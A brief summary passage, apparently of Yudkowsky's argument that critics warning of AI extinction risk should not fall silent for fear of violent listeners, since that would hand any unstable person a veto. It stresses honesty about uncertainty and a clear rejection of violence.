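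Yudkowsky objects to some people's view that critics should stop warning of extinction in case a listener turns violent, because he thinks it would give any unstable person a veto over what everyone else may discuss. Critics can make violence less likely by being honest about how uncertain the risk of extinction is and by clearly rejecting violence, but they cannot control every listener. If critics kept silent, it would also be harder for people to demand the laws that make private force unnecessary.
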